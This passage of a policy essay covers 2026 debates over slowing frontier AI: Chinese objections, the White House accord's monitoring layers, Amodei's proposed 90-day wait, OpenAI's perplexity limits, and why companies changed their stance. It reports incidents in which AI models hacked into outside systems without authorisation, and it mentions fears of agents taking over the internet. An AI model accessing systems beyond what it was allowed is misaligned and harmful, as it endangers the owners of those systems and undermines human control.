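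Chinese officials and state media objected to what Amodei had written about China in his essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. He also warned of "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else if China took the lead. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

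ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) includes a more practical objection from Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could reply that the chip controls make it safer for American companies to slow down, because a bigger lead gives them more time for precautions. But to Beijing, the same plan looks like a request to stay behind. Chinese leaders might still accept limits if they themselves feared losing control of AI, or if the United States offered them something in return.

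Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline can stop an accident from becoming a crisis without slowing AI development in either country.

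### The accord of September 29

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Huang signed, as did Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into outside systems.
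- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

These are sensible controls, but they don't limit how fast a company may develop or release AI. A company could follow all four and release a new model every month. The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". Huang, who had been dismissing the risks two weeks earlier, signed it and helped gather support, which suggests that the signatories did not expect it to burden them much.

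*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the idea came from Zuckerberg. He discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi and then circulated a draft. Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start" and Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own. That comparison is generous, because an auditor who inspects a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

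On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Eleven months earlier, campaigners had used nearly the same word for something they said nobody should build yet. Trump used it to promote a technology he had vowed that morning not to "stifle". Since both sides used the word comfortably, it probably doesn't carry a strong message about how fast to develop AI.

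### Proposals in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation based on his call. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to give the government power to block risky training. He also proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Under Amodei's rule, a company might be able to sell its new model during the wait, but it could not yet use the model to speed up its own research. The rule would therefore slow development more directly than deployment, whereas the 30-day review in the June 2026 order affects when outsiders receive a model.

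A fixed wait would also matter more as AI research became faster. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each much stronger model and can do no useful work on the next one during a 90-day wait. Each cycle would take 270 days, and the company's pace would fall by a third. If automation shortened the work to 60 days, the same wait would make each cycle 150 days and reduce the pace by 60 percent. The true effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model. Companies would also have a reason to argue that each new model was only slightly stronger than the last.

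Sacks also called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge has some basis, because a large company can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers. But these rules would require little of a start-up with no frontier model, and the wait would most set back a company that was using its best model to pull further ahead. A common limit on pace might mainly benefit whichever company is in front when it begins, if every company then has to keep its place.

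On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring progress towards a limit by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

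A numerical limit would make the promise easier to check. But perplexity is a poor guide to some of the abilities that worry people most, such as hacking. Companies improve these abilities by having models practise tasks and rewarding success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that the measure is easy to game and would push companies to do more of this training. If he is right, companies could stay under the limit while their models became more dangerous.

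### What changed with the wording

| Text | Who should act | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | All AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement of May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Nothing | — |
| Statement of October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
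| Employees' statement, July 2026 | The US government, with other countries | Nothing yet | — |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies, then democracies, then rivals such as China | Nothing, but progress would slow | Long enough to gain perhaps a year or two |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Congress | Use of a much stronger model to build the next, and risky training | 60 to 90 days for the wait |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | AI companies | Progress past an agreed limit | Until safeguards are adequate |

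In 2023, the signatories asked companies to pause and governments to step in if they didn't. By July 2026, the companies' own employees were asking the government to make slowing down possible. The change makes sense if competition is what keeps companies from slowing down, but it also moves responsibility away from them, because an executive who supports a slower pace can blame Congress or China when it doesn't happen.

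A pause is also easier to verify than pacing. Anyone who learned in April 2023 that a company was training a model larger than GPT-4 knew that the company was not pausing. Nobody can show that a company is failing to "pace" itself until someone says how fast is too fast. Amodei's proposed wait and OpenAI's proposed limits improve on the September essay because they are easier to verify.

The three statements from 2023 and 2025 do not mention China, which left them open to the reply that China would carry on. Amodei answered that reply in advance by promising that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown. In November he called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first. He accepts much of the framing of AI as a race and tries to argue for a slower pace within it.

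This approach may have reassured other executives, but it did not persuade Trump. He and many journalists treated "pace" as a polite way to say "slow down". They were right, since Amodei had written in bold type that companies must slow their progress. Using the milder word therefore did little to counter the argument that China would catch up.

The word "pace" may have helped win the companies' support. Their chief scientists signed a text with that word in its title and might not have signed one that called for a pause. But the two requests differ in substance, so the signatures don't show that the wording mattered. A fair test would be to ask executives to support the same 90-day wait, described once as a pause and once as pacing.

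### Release dates in autumn 2026

Two months after the endorsements, the companies were releasing models quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. All four came out after Hassabis backed Amodei's call. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later.

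The improvements were also sizable. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, or more than four months of progress at that rate.

The releases are good evidence that the September call did not immediately slow deployment. They are weaker evidence about development, because the companies had probably begun much of the work on these models before September. Amodei had also said that progress would still look fast with pacing. Google might have released five models instead of four without the call, though nobody has offered evidence of a cancelled release.

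Judging either campaign by release dates alone would lead to the wrong conclusion. Most companies ignored the 2023 request to pause, yet no clearly stronger model appeared for six months. In 2026, stronger models appeared within weeks, even though most companies had endorsed the request to slow down. It would be more useful to know when large training runs started, how much computing power companies devoted to them, and how much time passed between finishing a model and using it for research.

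Some behaviour did change. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which follows directly from his September commitment. The evaluators may find problems that delay a model, but their presence alone does not slow anything. OpenAI did slow down when it paused training for two weeks, but that was before the essay.

### Why the companies changed their position

The hacking incidents are the most obvious explanation. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed an incident too. Executives at competing companies learned of the same danger within weeks of each other. They may also have needed public incidents to take it seriously. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's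 models began hacking outside systems.

But the incidents cannot explain the whole campaign, because the July signatories based their case on the automation of AI research and did not mention hacking. Automation explains particularly well why they wanted everyone to slow down together. If AI helps to build better AI, the danger grows, and a company that waits may also fall behind faster than it would have in 2023. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed supports Amodei's account.

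Employees also applied pressure. Shortly before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told the BBC there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" if progress did not slow, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, and well over a thousand of their employees had just signed a public statement. An executive could have shared their fears, worried about losing them, or both.

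Company interest is harder to assess. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that all AI companies slow down. A limit on every company could protect that lead. That motive does not explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since they had more reason to want time to catch up. Perhaps they also wanted relief from the cost of racing, or expected the government to refuse and saw no risk in agreeing. The rapid releases in November fit the second explanation better, but they also fit a sincere wish to slow down only if everyone else does.

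These motives can coexist. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and also warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what executives believe. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

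The midterm elections on November 3 probably influenced politicians more than companies. Garekar describes growing pressure on members of Congress as the public turned against AI and data centres. The election could help explain why Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, held a signing ceremony for a safety accord five weeks before the vote, but it does not explain why Altman and Brockman proposed new limits four weeks after it.

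Incidents and automation therefore explain the timing best, while each company's interests shaped what it was willing to support. The word "pace" probably made it easier to get signatures for a position that many people in the industry were already moving towards.

### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Karpf objects to letting AI companies decide how fast to go, even if their fears are genuine. The political scientist Hélène Landemore proposes that a citizens' assembly could decide instead. She argues that an assembly could slow AI but slogans will not. Its members are ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss the evidence over several weekends and make recommendations.

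A citizens' assembly would avoid some of the problems with polls, where answers depend heavily on whether the question mentions China. Its members could hear the argument about China, ask how large the American lead is, and question someone who thinks the lead is irrelevant. They would not own shares in Anthropic or be running for election. They could also decide that AI should go faster, and campaigners who support the method have to accept that. The October 2025 signatories wanted strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence, and an assembly would be a better way than a petition to find out whether that support exists.

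It is less clear that an assembly could slow AI. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and the government put the change to a referendum the next year, where voters approved it by a two-thirds majority. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many. An American assembly on AI would need a similar promise from Congress or the president, and Trump has shown no interest in giving one.

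An assembly might also take too long. The Irish process took about a year and a half from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum, longer than the six to 12 months in which Amodei feared AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet. An assembly could work faster on a narrow question, such as whether companies should wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Its answer would not bind China, but an American president who wanted to negotiate a slower pace could show that the public had considered the drawbacks and accepted them.
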